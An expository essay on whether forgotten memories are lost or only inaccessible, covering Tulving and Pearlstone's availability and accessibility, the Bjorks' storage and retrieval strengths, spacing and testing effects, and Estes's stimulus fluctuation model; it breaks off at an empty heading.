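# Storage strength and retrieval strength: whether forgotten information is lost or only out of reach

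## What a failed recall can and cannot show

Many adults cannot recall the address of their childhood home, but if someone tells it to them, they relearn it much faster than they would learn a new one. This example comes from *Research*, an overview by Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's memory laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. It illustrates the old problem of telling whether a memory that someone cannot recall is gone or only out of reach. The Bjorks' theory, called the new theory of disuse, gives every memory two strengths, one for how well the person has learned it and one for how easily it comes to mind at the moment.

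Augustine of Hippo considered this problem long before experimental psychology existed. He reasoned that people who search for something forgotten cannot have lost it entirely, because when somebody names it, they recognize it as right instead of taking it for something new. He added that we cannot even look for what we have utterly forgotten. *From Augustine of Hippo’s Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* compares this passage with modern work on patients with brain damage, where the same distinction is made between damaged knowledge and damaged access to it.

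Psychology textbooks divide the life of a memory into three stages. In encoding, an experience changes the connections between nerve cells. In storage, the change persists, sometimes for years and not always unaltered. In retrieval, the person brings the memory back to mind. Xu, Prat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* that researchers infer forgetting only after a retrieval has failed, when the fault could lie at any of the three stages. Classical learning theory, which rested mostly on experiments with animals, did not distinguish storage from retrieval. According to Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, psychologists saw the need to separate them when they extended that theory to verbal learning in people.

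A failure in encoding is usually not forgetting. In *Forgetting*, Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007) give the example of a hotel room number. A traveller keeps the number in mind during her stay but probably never commits it to long-term memory, so it makes little sense to say thirty years later that she has forgotten it.

The standard terms for the other two stages come from Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966). An item is *available* if it is still in storage, whether or not the person can recall it. It is *accessible* if the person can recall it now, with the cues at hand. A cue is anything present at the test that helps bring the item to mind, such as a category name or a place. The memory trace is whatever lasting change in the brain carries the item. An accessible item must be available, but an available item may not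 be accessible. Accessibility can also change from one occasion to the next. A guest who cannot give her room number in the lobby may walk straight to the door once the lift opens on the right floor.

### Ways of testing memory

Whether a person seems to remember depends a good deal on how the experimenter tests them. In *free recall*, people study material such as a list of words, then produce as many items as they can in any order, without help. In *cued recall*, the experimenter adds a hint, which may come from the studied material or be related to the missing word by meaning, sound or spelling. In *recognition*, people see the studied items mixed with new ones and say which are which. In *relearning*, people study the same material again until they reach a fixed standard, and the experimenter measures savings, which is how much less time or how many fewer trials they need than the first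 time. Craik's *Paradigms in Human Memory Research* lists all four among the field's common procedures.

In an *implicit test*, the experimenter does not mention the past. A participant might fill in the missing letters of a word or try to identify a word under poor viewing conditions, and the experimenter checks whether she does better with words she met earlier than with other words. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, prefer to call such tests "indirect" and reserve "implicit" for a form of memory, because a participant can become aware of the earlier episode during the test without trying to. A good score therefore does not establish that she had no conscious memory of the list. By their definition, relearning is also an indirect test, provided nobody tells the participant that the list is an old one.

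Different measures of memory can give different results. An experience sometimes changes what people do even though they can neither recall nor recognise it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the experimental study of memory, wrote in 1885 that past episodes can "give indubitable proof of their continuing existence" without ever returning to consciousness. Failing at free recall therefore does not show that nothing remains, because other tests may still detect some memory.

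### What follows from a failure and from a success

A failed recall can mean that the information is lost or that it is only out of reach. de Hoz, Martin and Morris (2004), in *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, quote an early discussion of amnesia after brain injury, which proposed that either the injury had wiped out the record or the record survived but could no longer be revived by association. "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses," its author wrote. The problem is just as hard when healthy people try to recall a list of words they heard a minute ago. Tulving and Pearlstone observe that a listener could repeat almost any word immediately after hearing it, but still misses some at the end of the list. The traces of the missed words may have decayed or been displaced by later words, or they may be intact and the listener fails to find them.

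If a person fails to recall an item but later recalls it without new study, the item must still have been stored at the time of the failure. Koriat describes two cases. In one, Tulving had people study a list and then recall it three times in a row. Only about half of the words came up on all three tests, and a person might recall a word on the second test after missing it on the first. In the other, people who had graduated from high school 4 to 19 years earlier spent an hour a day trying to name the members of their graduating class. They were still recalling new names after as much as ten hours, spread over two weeks, so those names must have been in storage during the first hour.

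When a person fails to recall an answer but later succeeds, the success shows that the answer was still stored at the time of the failure only if the person could not easily have guessed it and did not relearn it in between. Relearning is hard to rule out when the success follows a reminder, since a reminder can also teach the answer.

de Hoz and colleagues found a way round this with rats. They trained the animals to find a hidden platform in one quarter of a pool. Then they destroyed part of the hippocampus, a brain region that this kind of spatial memory needs, in 18 rats, destroyed nearly all of it in 19, and gave 22 a sham operation. On a first test the rats with partial damage searched the correct quarter no more than chance would predict. At the end of that test the platform came within reach, for some rats in its old place and for others in the opposite quarter. An hour later the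 partly damaged rats favoured the old quarter, and they did so equally whichever platform they had met. A rat cannot learn the right place from a platform in the wrong one, so the memory of the right place must have survived the operation. Two controls support this reading. Sham-operated rats that had met the platform in the wrong place began to shift towards it, as one would expect of animals that can still learn, and in an unfamiliar second pool the partly damaged rats learned nothing from a single trial of the same kind.

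The rats without a hippocampus stayed at chance throughout, but this does not show that their memories were lost. The memory traces may have been stored in the tissue that the researchers destroyed, or they may have been stored elsewhere and the rats could not retrieve them without a hippocampus.

Recovery can also make a memory look more intact than it was. *The computational nature of memory modification* discusses an experiment in which rats were reminded of something they had learned to fear and, shortly afterward, received a drug that blocks the making of new proteins. They showed less fear a day later, but after six days the fear was back. This may have been a temporary failure of access, or the drug may have weakened the trace without destroying it and the reminder may have added some new learning to what was left. Successful recall therefore shows only that at least part of the memory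 was in storage.

No number of failed recalls can prove that a memory is lost. An untried cue might still work, as Davis and colleagues stress in several chapters, and a cue may disappear from the world without any change in the brain. David Rubin gives the example of a dead friend or a demolished building. Some memories that a visit would have brought back can no longer be recalled.

How strongly repeated recall failures suggest that an item is lost depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an item has an even chance of still being in storage, that a person who has it recalls it on one attempt in five, and that nobody can guess it. If the attempts are independent, a person who still has the item will fail ten times in a row with a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so ten failures raise the probability of loss from 0.5 to about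 0.9. But if all ten attempts use the same cue, and that cue cannot retrieve the item even when it is in storage, the probability of loss stays at 0.5.

Researchers have looked for behaviour that would point to loss more directly. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice, who studied patients with damaged knowledge of words and things, proposed that variable performance indicates trouble with access. A patient who names an object one day and fails the next evidently still has the knowledge, while failure on the same items every time suggests that the knowledge itself has degraded. The inference from variable performance is sound, but consistent failure is weaker evidence of loss, because a lasting block on access would look just as consistent. People's own reports offer another hint. *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know* (Umanath, Coane and colleagues, 2023) examined whether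 the two phrases separate failures of access from failures of availability, using older and younger adults' knowledge of news events. But anyone who says "I don't know" is judging from a search that has just failed, and may recognise the answer a moment later.

Michael Davis argues that to prove a memory is lost, one would have to record every cellular and molecular change that took place when it formed, and then show that all of them had returned to their original state, since any residue might support some retrieval or some savings in relearning. In an imaginary animal whose memory consisted of one chemical change to one protein, showing that this change had reversed would be enough. Nobody could make such measurements on a real animal when Davis wrote, and he doubted that anyone ever would in a complex one. He accepts that memories are lost in late dementia when all the cells that held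 them have died, but he finds this case too obvious to be of much use to a theory of forgetting.

Craik would object to the question of whether forgotten information is lost or only out of reach. On his account, a trace may be a change in the whole system's potential to carry out certain mental activities when the right context and task return, rather than a record stored somewhere in the brain. He thinks it makes little sense to ask what a trace is like while nobody is remembering, and compares the search for one to looking for pictures in the circuitry of a television set. If he is right, "available" can only mean that some set of conditions would bring the item back. That definition is workable, and it explains why successful recall is stronger evidence than failed recall. Success under one set of conditions shows that an item is available, but showing that it is lost would require ruling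 out every possible set of conditions.

### Holding everything equal up to the test

Single items that come back are convincing but haphazard evidence. To find out how much of ordinary forgetting is a failure of access, an experimenter has to compare conditions, and Tulving and Pearlstone state that the groups must be treated identically until the recall test begins. If two groups hear the same list in the same way and wait equally long, they have the same information in storage when the test begins, apart from chance differences between people. If one group then receives cues and recalls more, the difference must come from access. Tulving and Pearlstone's own experiment follows this design, with category names as the cues.

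Any earlier difference between the groups invalidates the inference. John Wixted imagines two groups who study the same words, one while also doing a second task. The next day, the distracted group recalls fewer words. It may not have forgotten faster, because it may never have encoded many of them. A test ten minutes after study could have shown this. Earlier tests can also create a difference. Retrieving an item makes it easier to recall later, as the Bjork Lab emphasises, so people who have taken different first tests no longer have comparable memories. For this reason, Tulving and Pearlstone gave a second test, this time with cues for everyone, but did not analyse it in detail.

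Comparing recall with recognition does not solve the problem either, although people commonly recognise words they could not recall. In a recall test a person has to produce the whole word, whereas in a recognition test she is given the word and only has to say whether it was on the list. She may have kept enough information to recognise a word but not to produce it. Tulving and Pearlstone therefore considered the comparison only partly relevant. With a cue such as a category name, by contrast, the person still has to produce the word herself.

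To show that forgetting has happened in the first place, one needs to vary the time and keep the cue the same. Wixted writes the condition as

p(R_i,t1 | q_i) > p(R_i,t2 | q_i)

where the left side is the probability of retrieving item *i* from long-term memory at time t1, given the cue q_i, and the right side is the same probability at a later time t2. Suppose someone dines at a restaurant by the name of Maria's Cocina. On the next day "Maria" brings back "Cocina", and a month later it does not. Since the cue is the same, nobody can put the failure down to a harder question. The inequality is silent about the cause, though. The trace may have weakened, or the person may have met several other Marias in the meantime, so that the name now leads to too many things at once.

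Psychologists and neuroscientists still disagree about whether lost storage or failed retrieval explains more of forgetting. Squire (2006), in *Lost forever or temporarily misplaced?*, reviewed memory impairment in people and animals, especially after disturbances of the nervous system, and favoured lost storage. *Engram neurons*, a review of work on the cells that carry particular memories, concludes that forgetting is often a failure of retrieval. Xu and colleagues favour storage. They estimated how fast each of 33 people forgot newly learned Swahili words, and could predict the differences from brain scans taken at rest (the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77). The most predictive connections were within the default mode network, a set of brain regions that they link to maintaining memories, and between that network and sensory areas. This is thin evidence for their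 conclusion, because they estimated forgetting from the accuracy and speed of people's answers, which measure access, and they acknowledge that the default mode network may also help with retrieval.

If Alzheimer's disease destroys memory traces, drugs that clear amyloid deposits from the brain could halt the decline but would not restore any lost memories. If the disease instead blocks access to the traces, patients might regain some of the memories they seem to have lost.

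The same question arises with machine unlearning, in which engineers change a trained model so that it behaves as if they had never trained it on certain data. If a language model then answers a question about that data wrongly or refuses to answer, the information may be gone from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or it may still be there and a differently worded question might bring it out.

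## The new theory of disuse

In 1914 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a law of disuse, which held that learning creates a memory, practice maintains it, and without use it decays. Most people would probably describe their own forgetting similarly. In *Interference and Forgetting*, Robert Bjork (2003) judges that the law failed completely as a theory and credits John McGeoch with demolishing it in a 1932 critique.

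The law of disuse could not explain why forgetting depends on what people do in the meantime. Someone who learns a list of words and then a similar list forgets more of the first list than someone who spends the same time on an unrelated task, though both have left the first list unused for equally long. The law also could not explain proactive interference, in which older learning makes newer learning harder to recall. A man who knew a friend for years by her maiden name may have trouble remembering her married name, even though he learned it more recently. Much of what people cannot recall also comes back under special circumstances, which should not happen if the memory had decayed.

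Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's new theory of disuse, published in 1992, kept the observation behind Thorndike's law, that people lose what they do not use. But in their theory, an unused memory becomes harder to reach and otherwise stays as it was. This requires two quantities where Thorndike had one. Clark Hull had already made a similar distinction in his 1943 theory of learning, between habit strength, the lasting product of training, and the strength of a response at a given moment. A rat that has run a maze for food hundreds of times still has the habit after a large meal, but it may not run. William Estes also made a similar distinction in 1955, in a model of how the cues around an animal fluctuate.

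*Forgetting as a Friend of Learning* (Bjork, 2015) relates the two strengths to Tulving and Pearlstone's availability and accessibility, and to the difference between learning and performance. Teachers and experimenters can observe performance, but they have to infer learning. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) gives the example of animals that wandered about a maze with no apparent aim. Once the experimenters introduced a reward, it became clear that the animals had learned a good deal while wandering. Conversely, people can improve quickly during practice but show little of that improvement a week later.

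### The assumptions

Storage strength is how well a person has learned an item, and it reflects how many connections the item has with everything else they know. Retrieval strength is how easily the item comes to mind, and it depends heavily on the cues at hand and on how recently the person encountered it. *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm, Bjork and Bjork, 2008) sets out most of the rules by which the two strengths change.

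Whether a person can recall an item depends only on its retrieval strength. If that strength is too low, the person will fail to recall the item, however well they once learned it. Recall scores therefore do not measure storage strength directly.

Storage strength affects recall only indirectly. It slows the loss of retrieval strength while the item goes unused, and it speeds its recovery when the person encounters the item again.

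Storage strength accumulates and never falls. Thorndike's decay therefore has no counterpart in the theory, at least as far as storage is concerned.

Studying or recalling an item raises both strengths, but it raises them less when retrieval strength is already high. This is the least intuitive of the assumptions. It means that reviewing something while it is fresh in the mind does almost nothing for long-term learning. Bjork and Bjork accept this consequence, writing that further practice teaches little or nothing when an item is most accessible.

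Recalling an item strengthens it more than studying it again does. A difficult recall helps more than an easy one, provided that it succeeds.

Finally, the Bjorks think that storage is practically unlimited but that only so much can be accessible at once, so making some items easier to recall makes others harder to recall. *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition rather than time* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes their 1992 chapter, in which they write that the loss of access is "not a consequence of the mere passage of time" but comes from learning and practising other things. Matuschak adds that the Bjorks offered no data for this claim in the chapter. Experiments on retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some members of a category makes the others harder to recall, later gave it some support.

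*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the loss of access. In its simulation, each memory is a point in a space where similar memories lie close together, and a cue retrieves the nearest point. Adding memories does not change the existing points, but as a point gains neighbours, its cue retrieves it less often, so its retrieval strength drops. The simulation also blurs the cues and weights memories by age, so it does not completely isolate the effect of competition between memories.

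Limited access to memories is useful because someone trying to remember where she parked today does not want to retrieve every place she has parked before. A person who learns a new telephone number keeps the old one in storage, whereas a computer that saves a new version of a file over the old one erases it. Bjork (2007), in *Inhibition as an Essential and Contentious Concept in Memory*, points out that people can often still recognise the old number and would relearn it very quickly if they needed it again. A driver who returns to the United States after a long stay in Britain also benefits, because his old habits recover once he stops using the new ones.

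The Bjork Lab illustrates the four combinations of high and low strength mostly with addresses. A woman's own address, after several years in the same house, is high in both strengths. The address of a friend she visited for the first time this afternoon has high retrieval strength but low storage strength, so she can recall it tonight but probably not in a few days. Her childhood address has high storage strength but low retrieval strength. Something a student heard in class earlier today, did not learn well and cannot recall now is low in both. A recall test tonight would give the same result for the woman's own address and her friend's, although she knows her own far better. It would also give the same result for her childhood address and what the student forgot from class.

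### A worked example

The following formula is an illustration and not one of the Bjorks' equations. Let retrieval strength R run from 0 to 1, and treat it as the probability of recall. Let storage strength S be any number from 0 upwards. Suppose that one restudy adds

(1 − R) × S / (S + 1)

to R. The factor 1 − R makes the gain smaller when retrieval strength is already high, and S / (S + 1) makes it larger for items with more storage strength.

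Now take an old address with S = 4 and a recent one with S = 0.5, and let R be 0.1 for both. A person would recall either of them one time in ten. One restudy adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the old address and brings it to 0.82. It adds only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 to the recent address, which ends at 0.40. The two addresses were equally hard to recall, and a single reminder shows that the person had learned one of them much better. (The formula cannot describe first learning, since with S = 0 a study trial would add nothing.)

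Jost's two laws, which long predate the Bjorks' theory, are about associations that are equally strong but differ in age. As *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* restates them, the older association loses strength more slowly from then on and benefits more from further study. The Bjorks' theory accounts for both laws if the older association has more storage strength, which is plausible because it has lasted longer and is still just as strong.

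The same paper raises a problem with the law about further study. If restudy strengthens both associations equally but the older one then fades more slowly, people will recall the older one better on the next test, and it will seem to have gained more. An experimenter therefore has to test people immediately after restudy to show that storage strength speeds the return of access as well as slowing its loss.

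### Spacing

People remember more in the long run if they spread their study over several sessions than if they study for the same total time in a single session. This spacing effect is among the most dependable results in memory research. On the Bjorks' account, it arises because retrieval strength falls between sessions, so the next session adds more to storage strength.

Two more invented rules extend the illustration. Each restudy also adds 1 − R to S, and each week of learning other things multiplies R by S / (S + 1). Suppose an item starts at S = 1 and R = 0.9. If a person restudies it at once, S rises to 1.1 and R to 0.95. If she waits until R has dropped to 0.3, the restudy raises S to 1.7 but R only to 0.65. For the first two weeks after restudy, she is more likely to recall the item if she restudied it at once. By three weeks, R is 0.14 with immediate restudy and 0.16 with delayed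 restudy, and the proportional gap keeps widening. Similarly, a student who crams the night before an exam may do well the next morning, but she will not remember much of the material for long.

In an ordinary spacing experiment, a longer gap also makes the material less accessible, so the benefit might come from the time itself. Robert Bjork and Ted Allen held the time constant in 1970. Their participants studied three words, then spent 12 seconds repeating numbers aloud, either three-digit numbers (easy) or five-digit numbers (hard). When a recall test followed, people got 45% of the word sets right after the easy task and 32% after the hard one. On other trials, they saw the words again after the task, repeated four-digit numbers for 30 seconds, and then took the test. They got 70% right if the task between the two presentations had been easy and 77% if it had been hard. The hard task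 had made the words less accessible, and people learned more from seeing them again.

Nate Kornell, Robert Bjork and a colleague reversed the spacing effect in an experiment that the Bjork Lab describes. Participants read passages about several regions of the world, with facts that were easy to confuse between regions. They then reread the earlier passages, either immediately or after a delay. Interference from the later passages made the earlier facts hard to recall at first, but it wore off with time. Retrieval strength was therefore lower at the short interval, and rereading then helped more than it did after the long one. If spacing worked through time alone, the longer interval should have produced the greater benefit.

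The theory describes how the strengths change but does not explain why an inaccessible item should gain more from further study. Bjork discusses several possible reasons. One is that cues change over time, so a later session ties the item to a wider range of them. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, people who restudied material in a different room later recalled more of it in a neutral room than people who had studied it twice in the same room. Another possibility is that a second presentation reminds the learner of the first, and recalling it is better practice when it takes some effort.

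Larry Jacoby suggested that learners skip useful work when the answer is still in mind. Someone who has just added 37, 15 and 12, for example, will remember the sum if asked again a moment later instead of working it out. In a 1978 experiment, he had people either read a word pair such as FOOT: SHOE or work out the second word from FOOT: S**E. Working out the word led to about twice as much later recall as reading it. But it helped much less if people had just read the complete pair, and could simply remember the solution, than if they had never seen it. The benefit returned when twenty other trials separated reading the pair from working it out.

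In *Optimizing Distributed Practice*, the best gap between sessions improved final recall by up to 150%, but accuracy first rose steeply and then gradually declined as the gap grew, so waiting as long as possible is not best. This does not contradict the theory's claim that lower access always means more learning. In the illustration, an item that the person restudies only when R has reached zero gains the most storage strength but starts again from R = 0.5, and after three weeks it stands at 0.15, slightly below the item she restudied at 0.3. A decline at long gaps would also be expected if a second presentation helps by reminding people of the first, since it may no longer do so after a very long gap. The decline fits less well with the idea that spacing helps by varying the cues, because the cues should keep changing as the gap grows.

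Learners often mistake high retrieval strength for high storage strength. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment in which people practised three sequences of arm movements for 18 trials each. Those who finished one sequence before starting the next improved faster than those who practised the sequences in random order. But when the experimenters tested the sequences in random order ten days later, the people who had practised one at a time seemed to have learned almost nothing. In a similar experiment with keystroke patterns, people who practised one pattern at a time were far too confident about how well they would do the next day.

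### Testing

Recalling something usually improves later recall more than rereading it does, even without feedback. This is called the testing effect. Soon after study, people who reread often do better, but the advantage of testing appears after a delay. The new theory of disuse assumes that recall strengthens memory more than rereading does, so it does not really explain the basic effect. Its more interesting prediction is that a test helps most when the item has become hard to recall but the person still succeeds. Intervals between tests should therefore grow, since each successful recall makes the item fade more slowly. Thomas Landauer and Robert Bjork found in 1978 that expanding intervals produced better recall than equal ones.

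The slower forgetting that often follows a test may have a simpler cause than greater storage strength. In *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, Kornell and Bjork (2025) assume that people recall an item only if its strength is above a threshold. A test without feedback then splits the items, moving those recalled well above the threshold and leaving those missed below it. Few items cross the threshold for some time afterwards, so people appear to forget slowly even if every item is losing strength at the normal rate. With feedback, the missed items can rise too, so the split should disappear and forgetting should look much as it does after ordinary study. An earlier experiment found both patterns of forgetting.

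Kornell and Bjork also tested the threshold idea in a new experiment with 99 people. They looked only at word pairs that participants had answered correctly on an initial test, so every item started above the threshold. People still recalled 96% of these pairs after 2 intervening trials and 91% after 20, but only 66% after 80. Forgetting sped up, whereas most studies find that it slows down. A curve of percentages is therefore a poor guide to what is happening to individual memories, and researchers have to be careful when inferring storage strength or retrieval strength from it.

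The testing effect also depends on successful recall. *Reversing the testing effect by feedback is a matter of performance criterion at practice* discusses conditions under which feedback reverses the effect. In one of the experiments it examines, participants recalled only 28% of the items in the first round of practice and no more than 30% after six rounds. Most of these attempts failed, and the Bjorks' theory attributes the large gain in an item's strength to successful recall.

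### Whether storage is permanent

If storage strength never falls, then everything a healthy person has ever learned is still in memory. This does not mean that memory works like a recording, although the two ideas often go together. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* reports a survey in which 47.6% of Americans agreed that a memory does not change once it has formed, and 15 of 16 experts disagreed. The Bjorks also reject this view, and they tell students to give up the idea that memory resembles a tape recorder. In their theory, an item can gain new connections, become stronger or become inaccessible, but it cannot lose storage strength.

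Twelve years before the Bjorks published their theory, Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus argued against the belief that memories are stored permanently. In *On the permanence of stored information in the human brain* (1980), they reviewed methods that were supposed to bring back lost memories, including hypnosis, psychoanalysis and electrical stimulation of the brain. They concluded that none of the evidence from these methods showed that all memories are permanent, and suggested that some memories are permanently changed or disappear.

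The best-known evidence that memories are permanent came from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who placed electrodes on patients' exposed temporal lobes. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, he evoked apparent memories in 40 of 520 patients, fewer than 8%. Even if all 40 had relived real events, this would show only that those particular memories had survived.

Elizabeth Loftus's experiments seem to point towards loss, but one that Thompson (2005) describes in *Memory* does not show that anything had left storage. People saw a car accident and then answered a question about the cars' speed that used either "hit" or "smashed into". A control group did not get the question. A week later, the experimenters asked everyone about broken glass. In the "smashed into" group, 16% remembered seeing some, compared with 7% of the "hit" group and 6% of the control group. Loftus proposed that information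 from the question had become part of the memory. However, the original memory may survive alongside the new information, with people retrieving the new information instead at the test. People who never noticed whether there was glass may also have inferred it from the word "smashed".

Some researchers still defend the idea that memories are permanent. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) write that there is "no decisive evidence" that stored information is ever permanently lost. They accept that the brain's capacity must be finite but think retrieval sets the practical limit. The lack of decisive evidence is weaker support for permanence than it sounds, because no number of failed recalls can prove a loss. Such evidence would be missing even if people lost memories every day.

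A linear layer, a simple component of neural networks, is a mathematical example of a system that in a sense never discards anything. Training adds one term to the layer's weights for each example, so the final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of these terms. How much each example contributes to an answer depends on how similar it is to the question. However, if two examples have the same input and call for exactly opposite changes, their terms cancel, and nobody could recover either one from the weights.

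*Two case studies of very long-term retention* describes a memory that survived for 67 years, probably without the person recalling it in between, and takes this as mild support for the view that undisturbed memories are surprisingly permanent. The same paper calls the general hypothesis "probably untestable and unverifiable", because recall after so long can fail for many reasons, above all a change of context. Critics can extend this objection to the Bjorks' theory, because a defender can attribute any failure of recall to low retrieval strength. Since nobody observes storage strength directly, no failure could ever count against the claim that it is intact.

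The experiments on spacing and testing support the separation of storage strength from retrieval strength, but they do little to show whether storage is permanent. The results would be the same if storage strength declined slowly over decades. A defender can reply that scientists test theories as a whole, and that this one has made predictions that could easily have failed, such as the reversed spacing effect, but those predictions don't require permanent storage either.

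The claim that storage strength is permanent can be made falsifiable by describing what slow loss would look like. Suppose a person learned two items equally well, last used one five years ago and the other fifty years ago, and now has the same very low retrieval strength for both. If storage strength is permanent, a single restudy should help both items equally. If it slowly declines, the item she last used fifty years ago should benefit less. This test would be hard to run because her brain has also aged and nobody can be sure that she learned the two items equally well.

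Biology may offer another test of whether memories are permanent. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* cites research on the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which long-term learning both strengthens existing connections between nerve cells and creates new ones. The added strength fades, but the new connections last. The paper suggests that the lasting connections might store the memory, while the changeable strength might determine whether the animal can retrieve it. That would give storage strength a physical basis, and researchers could check whether the connections remain after years of disuse. If they disappeared and relearning became as slow as first learning, anyone who believes memories are permanent would have to propose that the memory might be stored elsewhere.

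## Mathematical models of changing access

The Bjorks' 1992 chapter appeared in a volume of essays honouring William Estes, and its title pairs their new theory with "an old theory of stimulus fluctuation", the model Estes published in 1955. That model starts from a simple picture of a changing situation, and some of the Bjorks' assumptions can be derived from it by arithmetic.

Estes wanted to explain two changes that happen without further training. The first is ordinary forgetting, in which an animal that has learned a response often performs it less reliably after a rest. The second is spontaneous recovery. If an experimenter stops rewarding a rat for pressing a lever, the rat stops pressing (extinction), but it often starts again the next day.

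### Estes's drifting elements

The model treats a situation as a large set of elements. For a rat in a box, these might include the light, a smell, its hunger and its posture. Only some elements are active at any moment, and over time elements drift between the active and inactive sets. Only active elements can affect behaviour or be learned. Atkinson and Estes (1962), in *Stimulus Sampling Theory*, warn against equating the elements with nerve cells or any other simple physical unit.

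Suppose that in each time step an active element becomes inactive with probability j, and an inactive one becomes active with probability j′. If f(t) is the probability that a particular element is active at time t, then

f(t + 1) = (1 − j) f(t) + j′ [1 − f(t)]

In the long run, f settles at J = j′/(j + j′), which is the share of all elements that are active at any time. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from J by a = 1 − j − j′, so

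f(t) = J + [f(0) − J] a^t

After t steps, an element that started active is therefore active with probability J + (1 − J)a^t, and one that started inactive is active with probability J(1 − a^t).

Now let p be the learned share of the active set and p′ the learned share of the inactive set. The probability of the learned response, or of correct recall in a person, is p. To find p at a later time, one adds up the learned elements that are active by then, whichever set they started in, and divides by the size of the active set. Since the inactive set is (1 − J)/J times as large as the active one, the result is

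p(t) = p(0)[J + (1 − J)a^t] + p′(0)(1 − J)(1 − a^t)

Yamaguchi (2013) shows in *Isomorphism Between Estes’ Stimulus Fluctuation Model and a Physical-Chemical System* that the same equation describes dye passing through a membrane between two tanks of water. The small tank represents the active set and the large one represents the inactive set. Recall depends only on the concentration of dye in the small tank, which can rise or fall while the total amount of dye stays the same.

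If J = 0.25 and a = 0.8, then 25 out of 100 elements are active at any time, and in each step 15% of the active ones change places with 5% of the inactive ones. This example also assumes that a study session is long enough for a person to learn every element active during it.

| What happened | Learned elements out of 100 | Recall at once | Recall after three steps | Recall in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
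| One session | 25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| A second session immediately | 25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| A second session three steps later | 34 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| A second session after full mixing | 44 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All elements learned, then the active ones extinguished | 75 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

After one session, recall falls from 1 to 0.25 because the 25 learned elements spread over both sets, although none of them is lost. A second session given immediately adds nothing, because every element in the active set is already learned. After full mixing, only a quarter of the active elements are already learned, so a second session adds 18.75 more and raises the long-run level of recall to 0.4375. This spacing effect comes entirely from the drift. The last row shows spontaneous recovery, which occurs because learned elements drift back into the active set after extinction has cleared it.

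The equation also has a shorter form. Let P be the learned share of all the elements, active and inactive together. Then

p(t) = P + [p(0) − P] a^t

Recall drifts towards P from above or below. In the Bjorks' terms, p behaves like retrieval strength and P like storage strength. Recall at any moment depends only on p, but P determines how far p will eventually fall. A session that teaches all the active elements adds J(1 − p) to P, so people learn more when recall is poor. The Bjorks had to assume this, but here it follows because a session can only teach elements that are active and not yet learned.

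Unlike storage strength, P can decrease. In the last row of the table, extinction reduced the number of learned elements from 100 to 75. If the experimenter waited for full mixing and extinguished the response again, the number would drop to 56, and a third round would reduce it to 42. Each element supports only one response at a time, so new learning replaces old learning.

Atkinson and Estes also applied the model to experiments in which people study some items once and then take two tests. In the simplest version, only one element is active at a time. With the values above, three steps between events and perfect learning of whatever is active, a person gets about 23% of items right on the first test and wrong on the second, and about 4% wrong and then right, with no study in between. The model therefore allows the kind of recovery Tulving saw when people recalled the same list three times,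 but it predicts that losses will always outnumber gains. It also predicts that a correct answer will follow a wrong one more often as the gap between the tests grows. According to Atkinson and Estes, experiments confirmed the predictions about this gap, but results on the gap between study and the first test were inconsistent.

### Context and competition

Later theorists applied the idea of drift to human memory for words. Howard (2022), in *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations*, traces the development from the theories of the 1950s to models in which a person's mental context changes gradually and serves as a cue. Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, combined a drifting context with competition between memories.

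In their model, a person who studies a pair of words stores an "image" of it, which contains both words and some of the context elements active at the time. When she later sees the first word and tries to recall the second, she searches memory with two cues, the word itself and her current context. The probability that one search lands on image *i* is

C_i W_i / (sum of C_j W_j over all images + Z)

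Here W is the strength of the link from the word to an image, and C is the strength of the link from the current context. Z stands for competing associations from outside the experiment. After a search finds the right image, the person can reconstruct the answer from it with probability 1 − exp(−C_i − W_i). In most of the simulations she can make four searches. If she fails to reconstruct the answer once, she fails on every later search with the same cues.

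W grows with study time and does not change with delay. C depends on how many of the context elements in the image are active again at the test, so it rises and falls as the context drifts.

Suppose someone learns to answer "lamp" with "river", and much later learns to answer it with "candle". She studies both pairs for the same amount of time, and the context drifts as in the table. Just after she learns "candle", the current context matches the "candle" image fully (1) but matches the "river" image only by chance (0.25). If she has no other competing memories, a search selects "river" with probability 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. Three steps later, the match with "candle" drops to 0.63, and the probability of selecting "river" rises to 0.28. In the long run it reaches 0.50.

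The links to "river" did not change after she learned "candle". "River" became easier to find because "candle" lost its advantage, and for the same reason "river" interfered more and more with "candle". So the model produces both spontaneous recovery and growing proactive interference without any change in the older memory.

Earlier theorists concluded that learning a second response to a cue partly erases the first, because people forgot first-list responses even when asked for both responses to each cue. Asking for both was supposed to remove any competition between them. Mensink and Raaijmakers argue that the responses still compete during the search, and their model reproduces the forgetting without any erasing.

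Recovery appears only under some conditions. With Z at 0.001, recall of the first list eventually rises after the second list. With Z at 0.01, ordinary forgetting outpaces the recovery and recall only falls. When the links between the words are weak, recall dips slightly and then rises, so an experimenter who tested people at two badly chosen times would miss the rise. These differences may explain why laboratories disagreed about whether spontaneous recovery occurs in verbal memory. They also make the model harder to refute, because it is compatible with a rise, a fall, or a dip followed by a rise.

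W is this model's closest counterpart to storage strength, because it grows with study and survives any delay. But W directly affects the chance of recall, whereas in the Bjorks' theory two items with very different storage strengths can be equally easy to recall with the same cues and competition.

### Stability and retrievability

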